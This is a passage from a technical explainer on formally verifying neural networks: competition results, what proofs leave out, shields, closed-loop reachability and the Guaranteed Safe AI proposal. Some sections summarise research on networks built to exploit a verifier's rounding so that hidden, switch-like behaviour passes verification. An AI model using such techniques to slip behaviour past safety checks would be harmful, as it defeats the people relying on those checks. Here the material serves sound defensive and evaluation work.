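| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary training achieves about 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified training at ε = 2/255 roughly triples the error rate on unaltered images, from about 5 to 16.5 percent, and at 8/255 the error rate exceeds 40 percent. This makes it a poor choice for a component whose main danger is fog or worn markings, because it causes more errors on normal images and protects only against tiny alterations. It may be worthwhile if an attacker can alter the image.

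Timeouts also make comparisons uncertain. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but if all its timed-out images were robust, its true figure would be 74.6 percent, compared with at most 72.6 percent for the standard network. The 2,994 timeouts among 60,000 attempts used about 35 days of computing.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

The competition runs all verifiers on rented computers of equal cost and gives points for each correct proof or counterexample. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Its developers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it in two months.

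The winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on 12 of the 24 benchmarks, and the last column gives its 2025 result on the benchmark of the same name.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Proofs | Counter­examples | Solved 2026 | Solved 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% | 100% |
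| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Power-grid control | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 98.6% | 91.3% |
| Small YOLO object detector | not clear | 72 | 66 | 0 | 91.7% | 84.7% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
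| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% | 64.5% |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80.0% | 95.6% |
| Certified training, hard cases | not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% | new |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% | 62.5% |

α,β-CROWN left at most one case unsolved on each of the other twelve benchmarks, which include controllers for simple physical systems, malware classifiers and database software.

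Five image benchmarks account for 190 of the 209 unsolved cases: the vision transformers (77), the CIFAR-100 classifiers (40), the fully connected classifiers (28), the TinyImageNet classifier (23) and the certified-training cases (22). The published totals don't separate timeouts from errors and "unknown" results. The time limits were short, at 100 seconds for the transformers, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and about 30 seconds for the fully connected classifiers, so longer runs could probably solve more cases.

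The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, but some of its properties allow changes to only one pixel. Transformers also contain operations such as softmax, which are harder to bound with straight lines than ReLU. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the benchmark has almost no false properties that would expose an incorrect proof.

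The percentages also don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on a randomly chosen image. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the benchmark organisers removed images that a simple linear relaxation could verify. For the certified-training benchmark, they deliberately included cases on which α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds.

The ACAS Xu results show how much combining methods helps. Of the 139 true properties, a tool using intervals and input splitting proved 85, and a tool using linear relaxation without splitting proved 54. Five tools that combined tighter bounds with splitting proved all 139. In earlier work, single cases took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the time limit in 2026 was 116 seconds.

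### Progress since 2025

The same tool won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). On the 16 benchmarks in the 2025 main track, it solved 95.4 percent of cases in 2025 and 96.5 percent in 2026. Its overall share of solved cases fell slightly in 2026 only because the participating teams voted eight more benchmarks into the main track, several of them hard.

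Most of the gain came from CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN solved 129 cases in 2025 and 160 in 2026. The next two tools of 2025, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, also improved by 12 to 17 percentage points there. Easier test images may explain part of these gains, since on TinyImageNet α,β-CROWN gained only one point and NeuralSAT lost more than eight. There was no progress on vision transformers, and no tool proved any traffic-sign property in either year.

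The benchmarks still differ greatly from the cameras and networks of a real vehicle. The YOLO detector processes images of 52 × 52 pixels, and its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. Another benchmark, on recognising indoor objects, allows a camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by about 0.00025 degrees, and the winner solved 99 of its 100 cases. Only one benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, has about as many input values (1.2 million) as a full camera picture. It contains only six properties, and the verifiers found a counterexample to each.

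## Read a verification result: what the proof leaves out

"This network is verified" is short for the claim that a particular program found no violation of a particular property, for a particular set of inputs, in a mathematical model of the network. The deployed system can still fail even if that claim is true, so a reviewer should question each part of it.

### Is the property the one that matters?

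A verifier can prove that a network is locally robust even when its output is wrong. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is locally robust at any ε, because no change to an image alters its output. Likewise, if a useful detector misses a pedestrian and a verifier proves that small changes to the image don't affect the output, the proof only shows that the error is stable. A reviewer should therefore check whether the property requires the correct output or merely an unchanged one.

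A property can also require a correct answer and still allow dangerous errors. In the YOLO benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the property holds if at least one box still marks the same object with enough confidence. It holds even if the network also marks any number of objects that aren't there, which could make a car using this detector brake hard unnecessarily.

The power-grid benchmark, whose networks predict how a grid should run, has better requirements because they come from physics and equipment limits. For example, the power supplied at each node has to match the flows in the connected lines, and no line may carry more than its limit. But the designers set the size of the input changes and the permitted violation by checking whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample. That makes the benchmark a good test for verifiers, but a grid operator would need limits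 based on what the equipment can withstand.

For perception, the National Academies committee sees no clear way to specify even that an image contains a car. Verification researchers can reply that many components have requirements that don't depend on such definitions. Some of these requirements compare two runs of one network. For example, a part with more wear should never get a longer estimated remaining life, whatever the correct estimates are. The 2026 version of the VNN-LIB format can express properties that involve several runs of a network, which the old version could not. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track now provide their properties in the 2026 version.

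Bensalem and colleagues point out that object detection does have a fairly simple requirement, a limit on the error rate. The failure-rate target also requires such a limit. But an error rate depends on how often each input occurs, and the properties in the competition cover sets of inputs without specifying those frequencies.

### Which inputs does the proof cover?

The third ACAS Xu property, about an aircraft straight ahead, covers about one part in 40 million of the networks' input range by volume. That range includes distances up to about 60,760 feet, any direction and heading, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The volume understates the property's importance, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the range and the property targets a dangerous region. Still, "ACAS Xu is verified" sounds like a much broader claim than a proof of this property supports.

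A local robustness proof covers even less of the variation in real camera images. With ε = 2/255, it covers changes of up to two brightness steps per pixel value. If a passing cloud darkens the picture by 10 percent, a pixel value of 200 falls by 20 steps, ten times that limit.

Certification often fails even for these small changes. The standard certified-training network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 classifies 66% of test images correctly with certification and 17.5% correctly without it, and misclassifies the other 16.5% before any change. At ε = 8/255, the figures are 35.5%, 21.7% and 42.8%.

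Networks too large to verify do better against actual attacks. On RobustBench, a public ranking of networks under strong attack, the best accuracy is not much more than 70 percent, according to the National Academies committee. The main ranking uses CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, and the certified accuracy for that setting is 35.5 percent. The difference may come partly from real robustness that nobody can yet prove and partly from weaknesses that no attack has yet found.

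A certificate for a test image does not cover the next image the camera takes. Engineers could run the verifier on each new image, but each run could take up to 1,000 seconds, the time limit used for the certified-training networks. Without a known label, the verifier could also prove only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. Randomised smoothing can certify new images during operation, but it has to run the network thousands of times per image.

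One reply to this objection is to treat certified accuracy as a test result. If the 10,000 test images are a random sample of the images met in use, the CIFAR-10 network will be right and stable on 65.1 to 67.0 percent of new images, with 95 percent confidence. Bensalem and colleagues argue for this kind of claim. They think existing methods cannot give a provable guarantee for a system that contains a learned component, so they propose establishing statistical guarantees for the component and using formal rules to extend them to the whole system.

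The statistical reply requires that the test images resemble those in use. One of the competition's traffic-sign networks correctly classifies 96.5 percent of German signs, but only 88.2 percent of Belgian signs and 81.5 percent of Chinese signs, even though its developers left out sign types that Germany doesn't have. Certificates around German test images would not reveal that drop.

Another reply is to choose more realistic sets of inputs. In the competition's distribution-shift benchmark, a second network has learned to slant handwritten digits. The verifier must show that the classifier correctly reads every image this second network can produce within certain limits. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools settled all 72 cases in the 2025 competition, with 65 proofs and 7 counterexamples. These proofs cover changes to the whole image that can be much larger than two brightness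 steps, but only changes that the second network has learned to make.

If a network has few inputs, a proof can cover their whole range of values. The competition's "cersyve" benchmark concerns control systems with two to six state variables, such as a position and a speed. The property must hold in every state within the stated bounds, and the result assumes the equations for the system's motion are right. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases in both years, and half of the properties were false.

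### Is the verified network the one that runs?

Benchmark designers sometimes replace a network with one that is easier to verify. In one database system in the competition, a small network first selects which of several others should process a request. Verifiers don't support this kind of switching well, so the designers trained one larger network to do the whole job, and the proofs apply to that replacement.

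The verified network may also be only one part of the software. In the chatbot sentence filters, a language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies those numbers. The proof covers only this small classifier. A reviewer should ask for a list of all the software between the sensor and the final output that shows which parts the proof covers.

#### Rounding

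Even when the network is the right one, the computer does not calculate with exact numbers. Mathematical proofs usually assume real arithmetic, in which numbers have unlimited precision. Computers use *floating-point arithmetic*, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the rest. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example

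2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³.

The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. A computer that works from left to right in double precision gets 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can hold and rounding removes the 1. If the computer subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ first, it gets 1.

Floating-point errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny, so they matter only when a property barely holds. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard created such cases in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They adjusted the brightness of images until a verifier could only just prove the network robust, then found altered images within the proved limits that the running network misclassified.

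A dishonest supplier could do more damage by designing a network to exploit the verifier's rounding errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network whose weights differed so much in size that rounding hid part of its behaviour from the verifier. The verifier reported the network as robust, but a certain pattern in the image could change its answers.

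*No Soundness in the Real World* argues more generally that a deployed network's outputs can lie outside the bounds a verifier has proved, even if the verifier allows for its own rounding. Those bounds are valid for the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed network rounds too. The sum above could serve as a hidden switch that is 0 on the verifier's computer and 1 on the aircraft's. In the paper's experiments, networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic in a similar way misled all the verifiers tested.

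Engineers can't always control the order of operations. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check that another computer ran a network correctly, lists several reasons why deployed software can give slightly different results each time. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order, and software may merge operations or schedule them differently. Libraries that always give the same result are slower and take more engineering work.

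A common response is to prove the property with a margin. For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most about n × u × S, whatever order they are added in, where u is the relative error of one operation (about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision) and S is the sum of the products' absolute values. With 1,000 products and S = 100, the error is at most about 0.006. If the correct class leads by more than the total possible error, rounding cannot change the label. The same calculation also reveals the hidden switch, because its huge numbers give an error bound of about 6 in double precision, which is more than the switch's whole effect. But these worst-case errors grow from layer to layer, so the margin required in a deep network may be too large to prove.

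Some tools provide part of this protection. The developers of PyRAT say that it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for graphics processors, which PyRAT needs for large networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates based on how fast a network's output can change with its input.

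#### Quantisation and hardware faults

Rounding errors are small compared with those from *quantisation*, in which engineers store the weights with far fewer digits so that the network fits on a small, fast chip. Suppose a network computes y = 0.7x for x between 0 and 1, and a verifier has proved that y never exceeds 0.7. If the chip stores weights in steps of 1/64, 0.7 becomes 45/64, or about 0.703, so y can exceed 0.7.

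The proof would still hold if the limit were 0.71, but in a real network quantisation slightly changes thousands or millions of weights. It is safer to verify the quantised network itself, with a tool such as QNNVerifier. The competition's traffic-sign networks, which use only the weights 1 and −1 in most layers, are an extreme case of quantisation. No tool proved any of their properties in 2025 or 2026, mostly because the properties were false. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the 45 properties.

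A hardware fault can also change a stored weight after deployment. The latest version of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can analyse networks whose weights vary within given limits. A proof for such a network could cover the small changes from quantisation, but probably not a fault that makes one weight thousands of times larger.

### Is the verifier right?

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple check for the answer "unsat", which means the property holds. In the competition, a wrong "unsat" normally goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

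Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice, once checking the counterexamples exactly and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the number of wrong or unsupported answers in the main track, including violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
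| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |

The two largest error counts, for SobolBox and Agate, are less alarming than they look. SobolBox tries many sample inputs and reports "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, so they aren't proofs. Of its 437 errors, 403 concerned the sentence filters. Agate's developer traces many of its errors to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. An invalid counterexample wastes some of engineers' time, while a wrong proof can lead them to put a faulty network into service. The published totals combine both kinds of error, so it isn't clear how serious NeuralSAT's 94 errors and nnenum's 58 were.

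SoundnessBench gives stronger evidence of wrong proofs. All its properties are false, with counterexamples that are hard to find, so any reported proof is wrong. In 2025, NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of the 50 cases and CORA for 18. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in every case, but its team also designed the benchmark.

#### How contradictory answers both counted as correct

The jump from 55 to 437 errors comes from how the organisers treated borderline counterexamples. For example, the network from the previous section computes the absolute value of x for x between −1 and 1, so a verifier can prove that its output is at most 1. Another tool might submit x = 1 as a counterexample. The output is then exactly 1, which does not violate the property, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ any output above 0.999999 counts as a violation. Both tools could then get full points for opposite answers.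 Ladner and colleagues give this as the reason for changing the rules in 2026.

The 2025 results contain such contradictions even under the exact check. On the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, the organisers credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so at least 19 properties counted as both true and false. NNV came first on that benchmark. When the organisers applied the tolerance, they counted the counterexamples as evidence against NNV's proofs, and NNV received 19 penalties and came last. NNV's developers note that for large networks it can use a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of its "unsat" answers.

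A tool that claims a proof may be right even when other tools report counterexamples. PyRAT reported proofs for 97 of the 100 indoor-camera cases, while three other tools each found counterexamples for five. At least two cases therefore had contradictory answers, and PyRAT received two penalties when the organisers applied the tolerance. Either its proofs were wrong or the counterexamples were violations only within the tolerance, and the published figures don't show which.

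In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and they ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample refutes any claimed proof. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against other tools, so contradictory answers can both earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference software also rounds.

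#### Checking the verifier

An engineer might run two verifiers and accept a proof only if both agree. As with N-version programming, this helps less if the tools share weaknesses. SuperSimple, one of the 2026 entrants, calculates bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could affect both.

Errors can also come from misreading the property. The old VNN-LIB format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and these parsers differed in small ways. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for use in several programming languages.

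A verifier can also test itself. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the bounds it calculated. A result outside them reveals a bug. This doesn't catch everything, since ACT still had ten wrong or unsupported answers in 2026.

The most thorough remedy is for the verifier to write a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the absolute-value network, the proof would list the two cases from the previous section, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and for each case the inequalities that contradict y > 1.5.

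The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the inequalities in each case add up to a contradiction. It doesn't repeat the verifier's search, so it can be short enough for people to inspect, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. If a bug in the verifier produces a faulty proof, the checker rejects it.

Solvers for logic puzzles have produced checkable proofs of this kind for years. These proofs are harder to produce for neural networks, because a difficult property can require a huge number of cases, each with its own list of inequalities. The competition's organisers named mandatory proofs as a long-term goal in 2025 and 2026. Checkable proofs would remove most doubts about the verifier, but they would not make the property more relevant or extend it to more inputs.

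### What verification has been shown to do

There is good evidence that verifiers find faults before deployment, including the 1,182 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found in 2026. Engineers still have to check whether a counterexample could occur in practice. For the sentence filters, a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and the language model may not produce those numbers for any sentence.

Verifiers can also solve every case in a benchmark of small networks. Three tools gave the right answer on all 186 ACAS Xu cases in 2025, and three did so in 2026.

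None of the studies described here compares the failure rate of a system in service with and without verification, so they provide no evidence of verification's effect on failures in operation. The competition reports count settled cases, and Cohen and colleagues' runway study used synthetic images.

A successful proof doesn't lower the failure rate, because it leaves the network unchanged. Finding a counterexample and repairing the network can lower it. The possible improvement depends on the share of failures that occur in the region the property covers. If that region accounts for 5 percent of encounters and 20 percent of failures, repairing every fault there removes at most 20 percent of failures, and the repair may create new faults elsewhere.

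A study of the effect would be fairly simple to design. Engineers could train two copies of a network, repair one with the verifier's counterexamples, and compare their error rates on the same recordings from operation. The other copy should get the same amount of extra training, so that the amount of training doesn't explain any difference between them.

Supporters of verification can fairly argue that a measured failure rate is the wrong test for very rare failures. Testing cannot realistically show a rate of one failure in a billion hours, whereas a proof covers every input in its set, including those that testing might never reach. Aviation already accepts evidence of how developers checked their software, rather than requiring a measured failure rate. Collins Aerospace gives a similar reason for contributing its benchmark, saying that assessing a network's correctness and robustness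 helps show that it has no unintended functions. The argument is strong for a network with a few inputs and an exact requirement. An assessor could count such a proof as prior evidence in the conservative Bayesian calculation, but only for the failure that the property rules out and the share of demands that the proof covers.

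## Prove the system around the network

Whether an aircraft avoids a collision depends on how it responds to the network's advice and what the network advises next, so proving that the network advises a turn isn't enough. Engineers can instead state a property of the whole system, such as "the car never reaches the obstacle", and prove it using the laws of motion. Some of these proofs hold whatever the network outputs, some analyse the network together with the physics, and some assume only that the network's error stays within a bound.

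### Shields and control barrier functions

A *shield* is a program that checks each command before the system executes it and replaces any that could take the system outside a set of states already proved safe. Unlike a Simplex switch, which hands control to another controller, a shield can correct a single command and leave the network in control.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v and distance d, and its brakes can slow it by b = 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the distance to spare is

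h = d − v²/(2b).

The safe set contains every state in which h is at least 0, because full braking from any of them stops the car in time.

A *control barrier function* is a function like h that can be used to limit each command. In a simple form of the condition that Tabbara and Sibai use, the command must satisfy

(rate of change of h) + γh ≥ 0,

where γ is a positive constant the engineer chooses. At the edge of the safe set h is 0, so the condition doesn't let h fall any further and the car can't leave the set. For a commanded acceleration u, h changes at the rate −v − vu/b, so the condition becomes

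u ≤ −b + bγh/v.

At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop. With γ = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | Distance to spare, h | Largest permitted command |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | accelerate at 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | hold speed |
| 50 m | 10 m | brake at 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | brake at 5 m/s² |

If the network outputs a command to accelerate at 60 metres, the shield sends the nearest permitted command instead, which is to hold speed. Full braking meets the condition everywhere in the safe set, so a permitted command always exists. A larger γ makes the shield intervene later and more sharply.

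This proof makes no assumption about the network that chooses the commands, but it relies on the brakes and the distance measurement. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 metres per second squared, a car that starts full braking at 40 metres hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. If a camera overestimates the distance by 5 metres, full braking starts at 35 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. Engineers can allow for both errors by calculating with b = 4 and subtracting 5 metres from every reading. They also need a small margin because the formula assumes continuous control, while a computer updates its commands at intervals.

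Finding a suitable function is much harder for a more complicated system. Tabbara and Sibai note that the problem is NP-hard in general, and that existing algorithms handle only a few state variables and require the equations of motion. A neural network can learn such a function from data, as in their ensembles of safety filters, but the learned function has no guarantee unless someone proves that it meets the condition in every state.

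### Closed-loop reachability

*Closed-loop reachability* calculates every state that the network, the controller and the physics can produce together:

1. Divide the starting states into small cells.
2. For each cell, bound every command the network could give.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound where those commands could take the system by the next step.
4. Repeat from the new set of states until the time limit, or until the set stops changing.

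If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe when it starts from that cell. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may include states that the system can never reach.

Suppose a network brakes hard at 40 metres and gently at 50. If a cell covers 40 to 50 metres, its range of commands includes gentle braking, so the calculation allows for gentle braking at 40 metres, which never happens. Such errors accumulate from step to step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced them by combining the network and the physics into one network for the verifier, and by joining several time steps. In a taxiing example, an earlier method's final set of states was 175 percent larger than that of the paper's method.

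#### Collisions in ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an own aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. If a system is unsafe under these assumptions, it can't be called safe under less favorable ones.

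They worked backwards from every near mid-air collision, which they defined as a horizontal distance under 500 feet with no vertical separation. They calculated which states could have led to each one, going back one second at a time until the aircraft were outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network received them, which left a finite number of possible inputs, so they could run the network on each one.

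The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original system, without rounding, collided in the same situations. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

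The rounded system was proved safe when the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof is of little use for most unmanned aircraft. The original system allows a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof also applies only if the deployed system rounds its inputs in the same way.

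Simulation found far fewer of these cases. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced an average of 17 collisions. When they were also approaching vertically, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million of these encounters, no collision involved an own aircraft faster than 343 feet per second.

#### Taxiing and braking by camera

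If the controller uses a camera, the calculation also needs every image the camera could take in each state. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a generator, a neural network trained to produce realistic images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers that vary details such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of the steering network's 128 pixel values.

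The proof divides the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and shows that the aircraft stays on the 20-metre-wide runway from any sideways position if its heading error is reasonably small. The results were inconclusive for cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, probably because it has no time to turn. When the aircraft started on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds.

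This is weaker than Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet, its camera-based taxiing system. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives that requirement as always staying within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The proof also covers only images that the generator can produce, and the generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier study that found sequences of image noise that steer the aircraft off the runway. That finding doesn't contradict the proof, because their generator doesn't model such noise.

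*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) reported the first complete result on a harder benchmark, in which a car has to brake for a stationary obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres from the obstacle at up to 30 metres per second, and this range of starting conditions is divided into 10,000 cells. The colour images come from a *world model*, a generator whose variable inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting.

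| Images | Study | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The network can be responsible for only a small part of the 35 percent of cells with a failure. The car in the benchmark can brake at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, so the stopping-distance formula shows that about 32 percent of the starting states lead to a collision whatever the controller does. All but three of the unresolved colour cells had not yet been analysed.

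The generated images are again the weak point. On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, the greyscale generator scored 0.449 against held-out simulator images, and the colour world model scored 0.823. The only fully resolved version of the benchmark uses the greyscale generator, which is the less faithful of the two. Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects their world model to a camera. The method can still reveal faults, and they cite evidence that failures found in world models also occur in real systems.

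### Perception contracts

With a *perception contract*, engineers prove that the system is safe as long as the vision network's error stays within a stated bound, so they don't have to model the images. They then check on recorded data whether the error stays within that bound. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have used such contracts to prove the safety of vision-based lane keeping and automated landing. But they can only test whether the error stays within the bound, because the full perception software is too complex for a proof.

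The taxiing controller shows how a contract works. It sets the steering angle, in degrees, to −0.74 times the estimated sideways position in metres, minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error in degrees. Suppose the contract allows the network's estimates to be wrong by up to 1 metre and 2 degrees. The steering angle can then be wrong by up to 0.74 + 0.88 = 1.62 degrees. If both errors stay at their limits in the same direction, the aircraft settles where its true position cancels them out, 1.62/0.74 = 2.2 metres from the centreline. That is still on the runway, but outside Boeing's requirement of 1.5 metres. To meet it, the engineers would need a more accurate network or a different controller.

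The simplest way to estimate the bound is to run the network on images with known positions and take a high percentile of its errors. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used a more flexible method, which learns from data to give each estimate a set of values that contains the true one with high probability. A controller that used these sets landed a quadcopter safely on its pad, while one that ignored them failed.

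A bound that holds "with high probability" can still fail in many runs. The braking benchmark uses 238 images per run. If the bound holds for 99.9 percent of images and violations are independent, about 21 percent of runs contain at least one violation. Even a test on 10,000 independent images without a violation is consistent with a violation rate of up to 3 in 10,000, by the 3/n rule, so up to 7 percent of runs could contain one. A violation may do no harm, but the proof no longer applies to that run.

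Violations also tend to cluster in practice. In fog, for example, the error may exceed the bound in every image for a minute. Clustered violations affect fewer runs than the same number of scattered ones, but they are more dangerous. How often the bound fails depends on the network and the conditions, so each project has to measure this rate for its own operating domain.

### How widely researchers use these techniques

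*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. It classes 12 as reachability, 11 as SMT solving, 9 as model checking (which searches all the states of a simplified model), 7 as runtime verification and 4 as integer programming. Shields, control barrier functions and statistical risk bounds have one study each, though two of the model-checking studies also use shields. Many of the reachability and SMT studies analyse only the network, so proofs about the surrounding system are a smaller part of the field than these categories suggest.

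The networks were small or medium-sized. Many of the evaluations used only narrow benchmarks without real-world tests, and only seven studies explicitly discussed their limitations. The review doesn't include a count of studies that tested outside simulation. At least one, by Darren Cofer and colleagues in 2022, flight-tested a neural network for collision avoidance. Their proofs covered the monitor and the logic that switches to a backup flight plan, so they didn't have to prove the network correct.

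The counts describe only a sample of the research, because Newcomb and Ochoa searched four publishers' libraries, left out preprints and required certain search terms. Neither Bak and Tran's collision study nor the taxiing study by Katz and colleagues is among the 46.

### The proposal for advanced AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed extending this approach to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Clark Barrett, a co-author of the 2026 braking study, was also one of the authors. Their design has three parts:

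- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

In the braking example, the world model is the equations of motion with the value of b, and the specification is that d never reaches 0. Similarly, an AI that manages a power grid could propose a plan, and the grid would carry it out only if the verifier could prove that no line would exceed its limit.

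The main objection, which Andrew Dickson made in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that no faithful model exists for the harms people fear most from advanced AI. A proof is about symbols, and its relevance to the world depends on how well the symbols match it. Proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of the human body far more detailed than any that exists. Proving that a chatbot is harmless would require a model that predicts what people do after reading its answers, and a specification that defines harm mathematically. Specifying which images show a car is a smaller version of the same problem.

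The proponents reply that the model doesn't have to be exact and can allow a range of outcomes wherever knowledge is poor, as the car's engineers did when they assumed weaker brakes. The specification can rule out a few severe harms without defining everything people value. AI systems could help write the models, and human experts could review them. During operation, a monitor could compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a fallback if the two diverge. The proposal also allows for weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

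This approach is convincing for power grids, aircraft and other equipment with well-understood physics, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant. If the model allowed for every way people might react to an answer, the system could probably prove almost no answer safe and would refuse nearly everything. Like other guardians, the monitor can also miss errors, and it may detect that the model was wrong only after the harm is done.

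The best-known funded effort is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It set out to develop mathematical tools for writing models and specifications, and to try them in limited domains such as energy networks. The 2026 braking result gives an idea of how much work remains on closed-loop proofs with cameras. It covers a system with two state variables and simulated images of 32 × 32 pixels, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. A third state variable, divided as finely as the other two, would multiply the number of cells by 100.

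## Combine the safeguards and keep the estimate valid in use

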